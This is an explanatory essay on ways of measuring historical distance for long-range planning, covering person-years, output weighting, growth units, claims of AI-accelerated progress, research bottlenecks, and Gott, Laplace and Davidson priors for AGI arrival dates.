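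A forecast can be wrong even when it is based on enough history. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly 2,000 years. The curve rose to infinity in late 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact date was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the three researchers suggested in their discussion that social, biological or ecological limits would keep it in check.

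Still, the curve is a fair test of the rules because it satisfied every version. It used about 30 times as many calendar years of history as it forecast, and about 2.4 times as many person-years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that the curve was roughly right until the 1990s. By then the trend behind it had already broken. Population growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963 and is now 0.83%. Even a long history of a pattern cannot show that it will last through the forecast.

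### Does equal effort bring equal change?

Using person-years to measure historical distance assumes that a given amount of human effort brings about the same amount of change whenever it happens. One can test this by dividing the person-years since 10,000 BC into quarters of about 425 billion each and seeing how much the world changed in each one. Population is one of the few measures of change that go back that far, so the next table shows how many times it doubled in each quarter. The last row uses UN projections to cover the next 425 billion person-years.

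| Period | Length in years | Population at start and end | Doublings | Doublings per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 25 | about 10,000 | 4.4 million to 233 million | 5.7 | 0.06 |
| 25–1428 | about 1,400 | 233 million to 470 million | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 1428–1941 | about 510 | 470 million to 2.3 billion | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 1941–2026 | about 85 | 2.3 billion to 8.3 billion | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2027–2071 (projected) | 45 | 8.3 billion to 10.2 billion | 0.3 | 0.7 |

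Person-years do much better than calendar years over the past 12,000 years, although they are far from exact. If calendar time were the right unit, the last column would be constant, but its past figures differ by a factor of nearly 40. The number of doublings, which would be constant if person-years were exactly right, differs by a factor of about six across the whole period and is nearly the same in the two most recent quarters. Person-years would still have been a very poor basis for a forecast, since the next quarter will probably bring only a third of a doubling.

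Population is a crude measure of change, and other measures give different results. On the measures of well-being that Muehlhauser charted, the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than any before it, so the years from AD 25 to 1428 would count for very little. Taagepera and Nemčok's lists of events also fit only loosely with the assumption that more people create more history. The number of events per century rises toward the present, as expected, but it also peaks between 400 and 200 BC and then falls to a low between 100 BC and AD 1000, when the world had more people. Taagepera and Nemčok caution that less Eurocentric lists might change this pattern.

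*With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) reviews three reasons economists have to expect that population matters. People in a larger population can specialize more, more of them can come up with new ideas, and they can spread fixed costs more widely. These mechanisms suggest that a person today accomplishes more than a person in a smaller world did. If so, person-years understate how much of history is recent, and weighting each year by productivity or output would correct for this.

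Person-years therefore give a reasonable first estimate of historical distance, accurate to within a factor of a few. A planner can use them to check whether a forecast covers a period comparable to the industrial revolution or only to the last few decades. The planner cannot conclude from them that a transformation is due once enough person-years have passed, because effort is only one kind of evidence about when it will arrive.

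### Work in parallel and work in sequence

Eight billion people can do many things at once, but some processes, such as a child growing up, don't go faster with more people. Eukaryote Writes Blog itself raises this problem with measuring history in years of human life. It cites an estimate that 90% of all the people who ever earned a PhD are alive now, which means that most scientific thought is happening in parallel. It also notes that evolution works through generations, however many people each one contains.

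Suppose that a new medical treatment takes 1,000 person-years of research, which any number of people can share, followed by a ten-year trial.

| Researchers | Research time | Trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 500 | 2 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 5,000 | 0.2 years | 10 years | 10.2 years |

The first tenfold increase in staff saves 18 years, but the second saves less than two, because by then waiting takes up most of the time and adding people hardly helps. The same applies to history as a whole. The 171 years to 2198 may contain as many person-years as the period since 50,000 BC, but they span only about six 30-year generations, compared with more than 1,700 in the earlier period.

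The best reply is that many slow processes in the past were slow because few people were working on them. A larger population can also try many approaches at once instead of waiting for each to fail. This answers the objection for research, but not for generations or long trials. A planner has to count calendar time for those separately and add it. A larger population won't make today's young workers reach retirement age any sooner, so the ministry should set the horizon of its pension study in calendar years. For the college, person-years may be useful for judging how much new technology could change the demand for skills, but the country can't respond faster than it can build classrooms and train teachers.

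### Years that nobody spent inventing

About half of all people in history may have died before age five, and most of the others spent their lives farming, caring for children or simply surviving, so it seems odd to count all those years as effort toward technological change.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because T is a ratio. Suppose that only 1% of all person-years ever contributed to innovation. If the share is also 1% today, both S and Y shrink by a factor of 100, and T is still 206 years. T changes only if today's share differs from the historical average. If it is ten times that average, a year today adds ten times as much relevant effort relative to the past, and T falls to about 21 years.

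The estimate about PhDs suggests that the share has risen a great deal for formal research. It overstates the change in innovation generally, since farmers who bred crops and artisans who improved tools innovated without degrees. Even so, the correction probably makes T shorter. This objection alone therefore suggests that a planner who uses plain person-years is more likely to put the matching date too late than too early.

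### If the population shrinks

The forward calculation assumed that the population would stay at 10.2 billion after 2100, which demographers do not expect. Geruso and Spears calculate that if the whole world settled at the 2020 US fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. In that case, about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

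Measured in person-years, human history would be less than half over, because future people will probably live much longer than most past people did. Even 25 billion births at 80 years each would add 2 trillion person-years, more than the 1.71 trillion lived so far. The future total would still reach the past total, but later than 2198.

The decline could come sooner. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that world fertility is probably already below the level needed to replace each generation. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reports in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) that their model projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056. If it then fell by 1% a year, people would live only about 1.16 trillion more years in total, which would never match the total lived so far. T = S/Y would still give 206 years because the formula doesn't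 account for decline. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak later and higher, at 10.6 billion in 2092.

Population forecasts have nevertheless been unusually accurate over several decades, because most of the people who will become parents in that time are already alive. Geruso and Spears note that the UN's 1968 projection for 2000 was off by 4.6%, and its 1990 projection for 2025 by 3.6%. The choice of projection also barely affects the count of person-years over such periods. Under the UN's projection, by 2069 people will have lived as many years since 2026 as they did from 1950 to 2026. If the population peaks in 2056 and then declines by 1% a year, that date moves to 2073. The ministry can safely use person-years for a college that closes in 2070, but the estimate that it will take 171 years to match the person-years of all of history depends on birth rates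 too far ahead for anyone to forecast yet.

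## Adjusting effort for growing capability

A count of person-years gives a farmer's year in 1300 the same weight as an engineer's year in 2026. The engineer can probably get much more done, with electricity, a computer and seven more centuries of other people's discoveries. A planner can allow for this by weighting each person-year by how much a person could accomplish at the time, which gives a measure of effective effort. Future effective effort will probably match the past total sooner than the 206 years calculated from unweighted person-years.

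### What to use as a weight

Output per person is the obvious weight, because economists have estimated it for the past two thousand years. The OECD's *The World Economy*, which presents the economic historian Angus Maddison's work, estimates that output per person rose 13-fold over the past millennium but only by about half between 1000 and 1820. On those figures, a year of life in 1300 counts for roughly one-eleventh of a year in 2000. Output leaves out unpaid work such as raising children, and it counts $1,000 of haircuts the same as $1,000 of laboratory work. It also mixes cause and effect, since people produce a lot today partly because of inventions that others made long ago.

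Research productivity, the amount of improvement each researcher produces, is closer to what a technology forecaster cares about. But it ignores everyone who isn't a researcher, and good figures for it don't exist before the 20th century. It has also been falling, so using it as a weight could make recent years count for less rather than more.

Estimates of energy use per person go further back, because historians can work them out from food, animals and fuel. Energy use measures how much physical work people can command, but it counts gains in efficiency as losses of capability. An LED lamp gives as much light as an old bulb for a fraction of the electricity, so a household that switches would seem less capable than before.

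The historian Ian Morris built an index of social development from energy use, the size of the largest city, information technology and military capacity. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that the index had risen by about 900 points since the ice age. If recent rates of increase continued, it would reach about 5,000 a century from now. At that rate, about 1.7% a year, the index would gain its next 900 points in 40 years.

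How much change an index shows depends on how its maker combines the parts and how the reader measures change. Morris's projection for the next century contains more than four times as much change in points as the whole period since the ice age, but this is only about two and a half doublings. Morris doubts that anyone can picture the resulting world by multiplying today's by four. A hunter-gatherer who learned that output would rise 30-fold could not have guessed that this would require villages, kings and days spent plowing. Morris also notes that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries, which a projected trend leaves out.

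### The formula for growing effort

Let S be all past effort, Y the effort made this year and g the rate at which yearly effort grows. Over the next T years, people will add

Y × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

Setting this equal to S and solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + gS/Y) / g

As g approaches zero, this becomes S/Y, the formula for constant effort. With S/Y at 206 years and improvement of 2% a year, T is ln(5.12) / 0.02, or about 82 years.

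The calculation is inconsistent, however, because it adjusts the future but not the past. It counts a year of life in 2126 as 7.4 times a year in 2026, but counts a year in 1926 as equal to one in 2026. A planner who used the same method in 1926 would have counted a year in 2026 as 7.4 times a year in 1926. The adjustment makes sense only if human capability was constant for 50,000 years and began to grow when the forecast was made.

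A consistent planner has to reduce the weight of earlier years at the same rate. If total effective effort has always grown by 2% a year, all past effort adds up to Y / 0.02, so S/Y is 50 years instead of 206. T is then ln(2) / 0.02, or about 35 years. This is the doubling time, because anything that grows at a steady rate adds as much in its next doubling time as it did in its entire past.

| Yearly growth in effort | Years to match the past, adjusting only the future | Years to match the past, adjusting both |
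|---|---|---|
| 1% | 112 | 69 |
| 2% | 82 | 35 |
| 3% | 66 | 23 |
| 5% | 48 | 14 |

Steady growth describes the distant past poorly. At 2% a year, a year of life in 1300 would count for about one two-millionth of a year today, whereas Maddison's figures suggest something like a tenth, so historical estimates are better where they exist.

The Economist's *Two thousand years in one chart* (2011) used an updated version of Maddison's data to compare periods by their economic output and by the person-years lived in them. The ten years from 2001 to 2010 produced more than 23% of all goods and services since AD 1 but accounted for only 6% of the person-years. According to Conversable Economist, the 20th century produced another 55%, which leaves about 22% for the 19 centuries before it.

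If ten years produced 23% of the world's output since AD 1, that total equals about 43 years of output at the decade's average rate. Annual output was above that average by the end of the decade, so the ratio of total to annual output (S/Y) was then nearer 37 years. With growth of 3% a year, the world would produce that total again in about 25 years, by around 2036. Starting the same calculation at the end of 2026 gives about 2051.

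Weighting by output also makes the choice of starting date matter much less. The 419 billion person-years between 10,000 BC and AD 1 add 41 years to the wait when every year of life counts equally. But people produced so little in that period that, weighted by output, those person-years equal only about five years of production at the 2001–2010 rate.

For the employment ministry, the choice of weight changes the comparison by a factor of ten. The 44 years until its planned college closes in 2070 will contain about 417 billion person-years on UN projections, or 24% of the 1.71 trillion lived so far. At 3% growth, they will contain about two and a half times as much output as all the years since AD 1. Weighting by output implies that nearly a quarter of all change since the Roman Empire took place between 2001 and 2010, which few historians would accept, so it probably gives recent years too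 much weight. Plain person-years probably give them too little, so the two measures together make a reasonable, though very wide, range for historical distance.

### Dating events by growth factor

A forecaster can also use economic growth instead of years to measure time. The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Future Timeline, in Econ Growth Units*, proposed asking how many times larger the world economy will be when an event happens. Hanson estimated that the economy, along with technological ability, grew about tenfold between each of the following dates. The yearly growth rates are calculated from the number of years between dates.

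| From | To | Years | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3700 BC | 800 BC | 2,900 | 0.08% |
| 800 BC | 1700 | 2,500 | 0.09% |
| 1700 | 1895 | 195 | 1.2% |
| 1895 | 1966 | 71 | 3.3% |
| 1966 | 2018 | 52 | 4.5% |

At the most recent rate, the next tenfold increase would take another 52 years, ending in 2070, when the ministry's college is due to close. By this measure, the college's officials are looking about as far ahead as someone in 1966 looking to 2018, or someone in 800 BC looking to 1700.

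Hanson proposed this because calendar forecasts bunch together. People who expect progress to speed up greatly, but don't know when, will give similar dates for very different events, because they expect nearly everything difficult to happen soon after the speed-up. Suppose three events will happen when the economy is 100, 10,000 and 1 million times its size in 2018. At the growth rate of 1966 to 2018, the economy grows by a factor of 100 every 104 years, so the events fall in 2122, 2226 and 2330. If growth instead jumps to 30% a year in 2040, they fall in about 2054, 2071 and 2089. Two forecasters could agree about how difficult the events are and still disagree about the date of the last one by more than 240 years.

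To try the method, Hanson ran 20 polls on Twitter in July 2020, with 95 to 175 responses each. Respondents could choose a growth factor of less than 100, 100 to 10,000, or 10,000 to 1 million, or a final option that combined much larger factors with "never". He then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate a median and the chance that the event never happens.

Hanson thought many of the results were reasonable but had several complaints. Respondents expected animals to supply less than 10% of human protein within 21 years, which seemed to him far too soon. Changing the unit also had not stopped the answers from bunching. The medians for four very different events, including the first "ems" (computer emulations of human brains), the revival of frozen people and AI earning nine times as much as humans, fell within a factor of about two, or between 2165 and 2181 at constant growth. He thought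 it would be much harder for AI to outcompete ems than humans, so those milestones should have been further apart.

The main complaint was about the probabilities the polls implied for "never", which were a 50% chance that the human population would never fall below half of an earlier peak and a 22% chance that economic growth would never slow down. Hanson called the growth figure crazy, because a universe with finite matter and energy cannot support exponential growth forever. An event that has some chance of happening in every period will almost certainly happen eventually, unless that chance keeps shrinking toward zero. Hanson suspected that the answer options partly caused these results, and suggested letting people choose "never" separately and offering larger growth factors.

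These polls are weak evidence about the future, since they reached a small group of people who follow one economist, and the exact medians depend on a curve drawn through four percentages. The unit is more useful, because it lets a planner ask how hard something is without asking how fast the world will grow. The planner still needs a growth forecast to turn the answer into a date, and the choice of forecast can change the date a great deal even without a transformation. At growth of 3.5% a year, the average that Morris's interviewer used, a factor of 100 takes until 2152 instead of 2122.

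### Claims of compressed time

Several writers have claimed that a coming period will contain many times its length in progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The calculation assumes that the rate doubles every ten years. Kurzweil's total matches a sum that counts each decade at the speed reached by its end:

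10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method gives Kurzweil's claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of a later talk, gives figures that also fit the method: 10,000 years' worth of change in 90 years and 20,000 in 100. With smooth growth, the century would bring about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 years' worth would take 30 years. Rounding up matters less than the doubling time, which Kurzweil inferred mainly from trends in computing and lists of major inventions.

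CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years against the past. Doubling every ten years means growth of about 7% a year. If the rate had always grown that fast, the ten years from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much progress as the previous million years. Kurzweil could answer that progress used to accelerate more slowly, and he wrote that the 20th century brought about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2001. But by his figures, the world should then have seen as much progress between 2001 and about 2015 as in the whole 20th century. Computing may have come close, but medicine, transport and household technology clearly didn't.

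More recent claims count time from when AI reaches a certain level of ability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has an interest in such forecasts, predicted a "compressed 21st century" for biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, with 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

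Amodei's estimate assumes that biology will progress at ten times its usual rate for 5 to 10 years. He bases the factor of ten on how biologists make discoveries. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei thinks a hundredfold speed-up is much less likely, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

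Amodei suggests that human lifespan could double to about 150 years. If he is right, some planning horizons should become longer. The ministry's pension promise to a worker who is now 25 ends in 2091 if the worker lives to 90, but in 2151 if the worker lives to 150.

The most detailed calculation comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade, beginning soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers. Their model uses an equation from growth economics, in which R is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant:

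growth rate of A = α × R^0.75 / A^2.4

The power of 0.75 reflects duplication, since twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much. Dividing by A^2.4 makes further progress harder as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows at a steady 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Making it grow ten times as fast takes two steps:

- To reach the faster rate at once, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), which is 21.5.
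- To stay there for ten years as ideas get harder to find, effort has to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade.

Together that is about a 620-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it with the supply of AI research. They estimate that AI companies are making models about ten times cheaper to run each year and adding about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on, so the "AI population" can grow about 25-fold a year. Their conservative case assumes only fivefold annual growth after AI matches human researchers. In their model, that still multiplies research effort by about 10 million in a decade, enough for roughly three centuries of progress.

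A simpler case uses the person-year count. If effective effort stays constant for five years and then becomes ten times as large, the time needed to match past effort falls from 206 years to 5 + 201/10, or about 25 years. The table shows how this time depends on when the increase starts.

| Increase starts in | Wait with tenfold effort | Wait with hundredfold effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25 years | 7 years |
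| 20 years | 39 years | 22 years |
| 50 years | 66 years | 52 years |

With a hundredfold speed-up, the wait is almost the same as the time until the speed-up starts. A planner who expects a very large speed-up therefore gains little from refining the count of past effort, and should instead estimate more carefully when the speed-up will start.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

More research effort does not guarantee faster progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity by dividing US productivity growth by the number of researchers that research spending could pay for. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth had been stable or falling, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. They found similar declines in narrower fields. Doubling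 the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year.

On these figures, a calendar year in the 2000s brought only a little over half as much proportional growth as one in the 1930s, despite the 23-fold increase in research. Calendar years are therefore a better measure of progress than research effort for the US economy over that period. The growth-adjusted formula also covers this case, because g can be negative. If each year's effort accomplishes 1% less than the last, all future effort adds up to only 100 times this year's, so it would never reach the 206 years' worth of effort in the plain count.

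Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, so going from 1 million to 2 million transistors counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A comment on their paper in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this benchmark. If chip density doubles every two years for 43 years, it grows about 3 million-fold. Measured in transistors instead of doublings, a researcher's productivity rose more than 100,000-fold, while Bloom and colleagues recorded an 18-fold fall. They acknowledge that their question is whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For living standards, proportional growth is probably the better measure, since an extra $1,000 a year changes a poor person's life far more than a rich person's.

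Recent evidence challenges the explanation that ideas are getting harder to find more than it challenges the numbers. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed US companies' research spending, patents and sales from 1977 to 2021. Over that period, companies got more patents per dollar of research. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the mid-2010s about 4.8% more. Growth in a company's patents also remained linked to growth in its sales per worker, but the part of sales growth per worker that came from other factors declined.

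Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because many ideas are never patented and companies may apply for patents more readily than they used to. Fort and colleagues partly address the second problem by counting "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that companies produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. It argues that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative companies, so less productive competitors keep more of their customers.

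*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 Census Bureau working paper on US manufacturing, also found that research spending became more effective at raising productivity between 1976 and 2018. But it concluded that research must be going out of date faster, as rivals overtake one another. A company can therefore get more from each project while the economy as a whole gains less.

These findings make an "army" of AI researchers look more useful for producing inventions but less useful for economic growth. If Bloom and colleagues are right, adding enough researchers solves the problem. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), which employs one of Fort's coauthors, points out that adding researchers may not work if the constraint lies elsewhere. A planner interested in what technology can do should therefore expect a larger speed-up than one interested in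 wages or tax revenue.

### What doesn't speed up with thought

Even with unlimited thinking, a project can still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some by people and some by machines. In the main example, the overall speed is a harmonic mean, an average that depends most on the slowest tasks. Computer engineers use the same rule, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

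Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending, which is about their share today if everything other than labor counts as machines. If they became infinitely good at their present tasks, the remaining two-thirds would still take as long as before, and research would speed up by a factor of only (2/3)^−2, or 2.25. For research to go faster than that, machines would also have to take over human tasks.

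| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up, with infinitely capable machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones's model therefore allows Amodei's tenfold speed-up only if AI takes over at least a little more than half of what human researchers do, and at that share the systems would have to be infinitely capable. If AI takes over 80% of human tasks, machines need to become only ten times as productive as they are now. These results are optimistic in one respect, because they assume that all machines improve, including microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings as well as AI. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks and took over no human ones, the maximum speed-up would be 1.44 times.

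The results depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones. Jones cites earlier estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the harmonic mean was about right for the median field. Those estimates came from differences between people on research teams, so they may not apply to AI. Jones also uses economics as an example. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but progress in the field has not sped up nearly as much.

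In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that experiments, missing data, laws and people's habits limit what intelligence can do, but argues that AI would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing lab robots or human assistants. In Jones's terms, this means taking over most of the human tasks. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around slow steps over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. Some delays shrink when a treatment works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks new drugs could take about a year from start to finish.

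MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, software and simulation could advance enormously even if particle physics stood still. Abundant AI labor could also design better experiments and get more from existing data. To allow for physical limits, they raise their estimate of the research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade to a 10,000-fold increase, still far below the 10 million-fold increase in their conservative scenario. But they also try a harsher model in which extra researchers soon run out of work that they can do in parallel. In that model, a 10 million-fold increase makes technology grow about 13 times as fast, only a little above the tenfold target, and they concede that their case is no longer clear.

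The disagreement is mainly about what share of research AI can take over, so it has to be settled field by field. Jones expects very large gains where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics and software design, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics. A forecast that multiplies all technological progress by ten leaves out these differences. AI development has already sped up, but because much of it is software, this is weak evidence of how quickly new drugs or power stations will arrive.

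Institutions may be slower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They compare the effect to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. For the ministry, setting a budget every year in such a decade would be like setting one every ten years now.

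Demand for the college's programming courses could change within a few years, while hospitals and laboratories would still need people to run trials and handle equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some workers to move into running experiments when experiments become the bottleneck, so demand for laboratory technicians could rise for a time before robots take over. The ministry could reasonably plan its programming courses only a few years ahead and its laboratories further ahead.

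## Estimating arrival dates from time and effort already spent

A planner who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can still choose a forecast horizon long enough to have a stated probability, such as 80%, of including its arrival. This requires a probability distribution over arrival dates. The simplest distributions are based only on history: how long people have tried to build such a system, how much effort they have made, and how the world economy has grown. These methods are crude and ignore what current AI systems can do, but they give a starting estimate that other evidence can raise or lower.

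### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published one of the shortest methods in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). It assumes only that the observer has come across something at an ordinary moment in its lifetime. The share of the lifetime that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. There is a 25% chance, for example, that no more than a quarter has passed, in which case the future is at least three times as long as the past. In general:

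P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

Setting Y to 1 gives an even chance that something will last at least as long again as it already has. Gott prefers a 95% range for the remaining life, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. He applies this range to humans in PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so it should last at least 5,100 more years but less than 7.8 million.

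For AI, the count can start in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. As of the end of 2026, researchers have gone 70 years without building AGI. Gott's rule gives them an even chance of succeeding within another 70 years, by 2096, and a 12.5% chance of succeeding by 2036.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a test on the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. The 95% range was right for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. The physicist Carlton Caves thinks such tests prove very little. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he points out that in any large group chosen without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives. But a particular 60-year-old does not have a 50% chance of living to 120.

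In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

A forecast of how long something will last should depend on how long people expected such things to last before they learned its age. Once they know the age, they rule out any shorter lifetimes and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This gives Gott's rule only if they thought the chance of a total lifetime T was proportional to 1/T², which means they had no typical length in mind. Caves concludes that the rule is the best option when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and a poor one otherwise. Planners know something about how long ambitious research takes,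 so 2096 is a default for someone who has not yet used that knowledge.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance was equally likely at the start. For a project that has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule gives:

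- chance of success in the next trial: 1 / (n + 2)
- chance of at least one success in the next m trials: m / (n + m + 1)

If each year since 1956 counts as one failed trial, n is 70 at the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1/72, or 1.4%, and the chance by 2036 is 10/81, or 12.3%. Gott's rule gives almost the same answer, and the two rules are practically identical for long records.

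Laplace's rule is clearly too optimistic about early success in research. With n at zero, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have been that confident in 1956. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that the result also depends on the length of each trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

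### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the 50% with a more realistic figure. The forecaster chooses p, the chance that the first trial succeeds, based on how long comparable projects have taken. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1 / (1/p + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

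Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. For yearly trials, Davidson prefers 1/300, which implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI within 299 years. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. At the end of 2020, after 64 failures, the chance of AGI was 1/364 for the next year and 16/379, or 4.2%, by the end of 2036.

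A low p also makes past failure less informative. Sixty-four failures reduce the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/364 under Davidson's. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after a few decades. AI researchers' long effort without success is therefore a weaker reason for doubt than it sounds.

The formula includes an input for how quickly to learn from failure, which Davidson calls the number of "virtual successes" and usually sets to 1. Setting it to 0.5 makes each failure count double, which lowers the figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

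### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried a second unit, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. Counting each researcher-year equally would have put most of the probability in a span of about 20 years, because the field was growing so fast.

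To compare the two units, Davidson assumed that the yearly figures suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth, so the 64 years to 2020 count as 159 trials and the 16 years to 2036 as another 40. The chance by 2036 is then

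40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8%

The third unit is a 1% increase in the most computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. For this unit, Davidson assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that one doubling of research effort was worth about five doublings of computation. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. The last two columns assume different amounts of spending by developers on computation for the largest system in 2036.

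| First-trial chance for one year | Years | Researcher-years | Computation, $100 million | Computation, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 13% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% | 11% | 20% |

Changing the unit can triple the answer, but changing p has a larger effect. Davidson's overall estimate for computation was 15%, partly because he gave weight to a much later starting date.

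Davidson gave the three units equal weight and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reports the corresponding estimates as 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Forecasters who consider AI systems directly now give AGI much higher odds, and the expert panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The gap is partly due to the method, which counts each year without AGI as a failure, however much AI improved that year. In 2021 Davidson listed scientific research among the tasks AI was not close to doing as well as people, but AI systems now do some of it.

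### Which clock is right for AI?

Researchers disagree about whether progress in AI depends mainly on time, labor or computation. Several debated this in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a post that criticized forecasts based on the computing power of brains and evolution. Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should use all three but give the most weight to computation, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few.

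Vanessa Kosoy replied that even a constant number of researchers keeps finding better algorithms, so slow growth in labor doesn't make labor unimportant. She doubted that any amount of computation would let a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested combining the two views by supposing that each algorithm improves with more computation up to a point, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range.

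Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending over 1,000 times less. Hardware therefore looks more important than algorithms for reaching the 1995 standard. Algorithms look more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any hardware.

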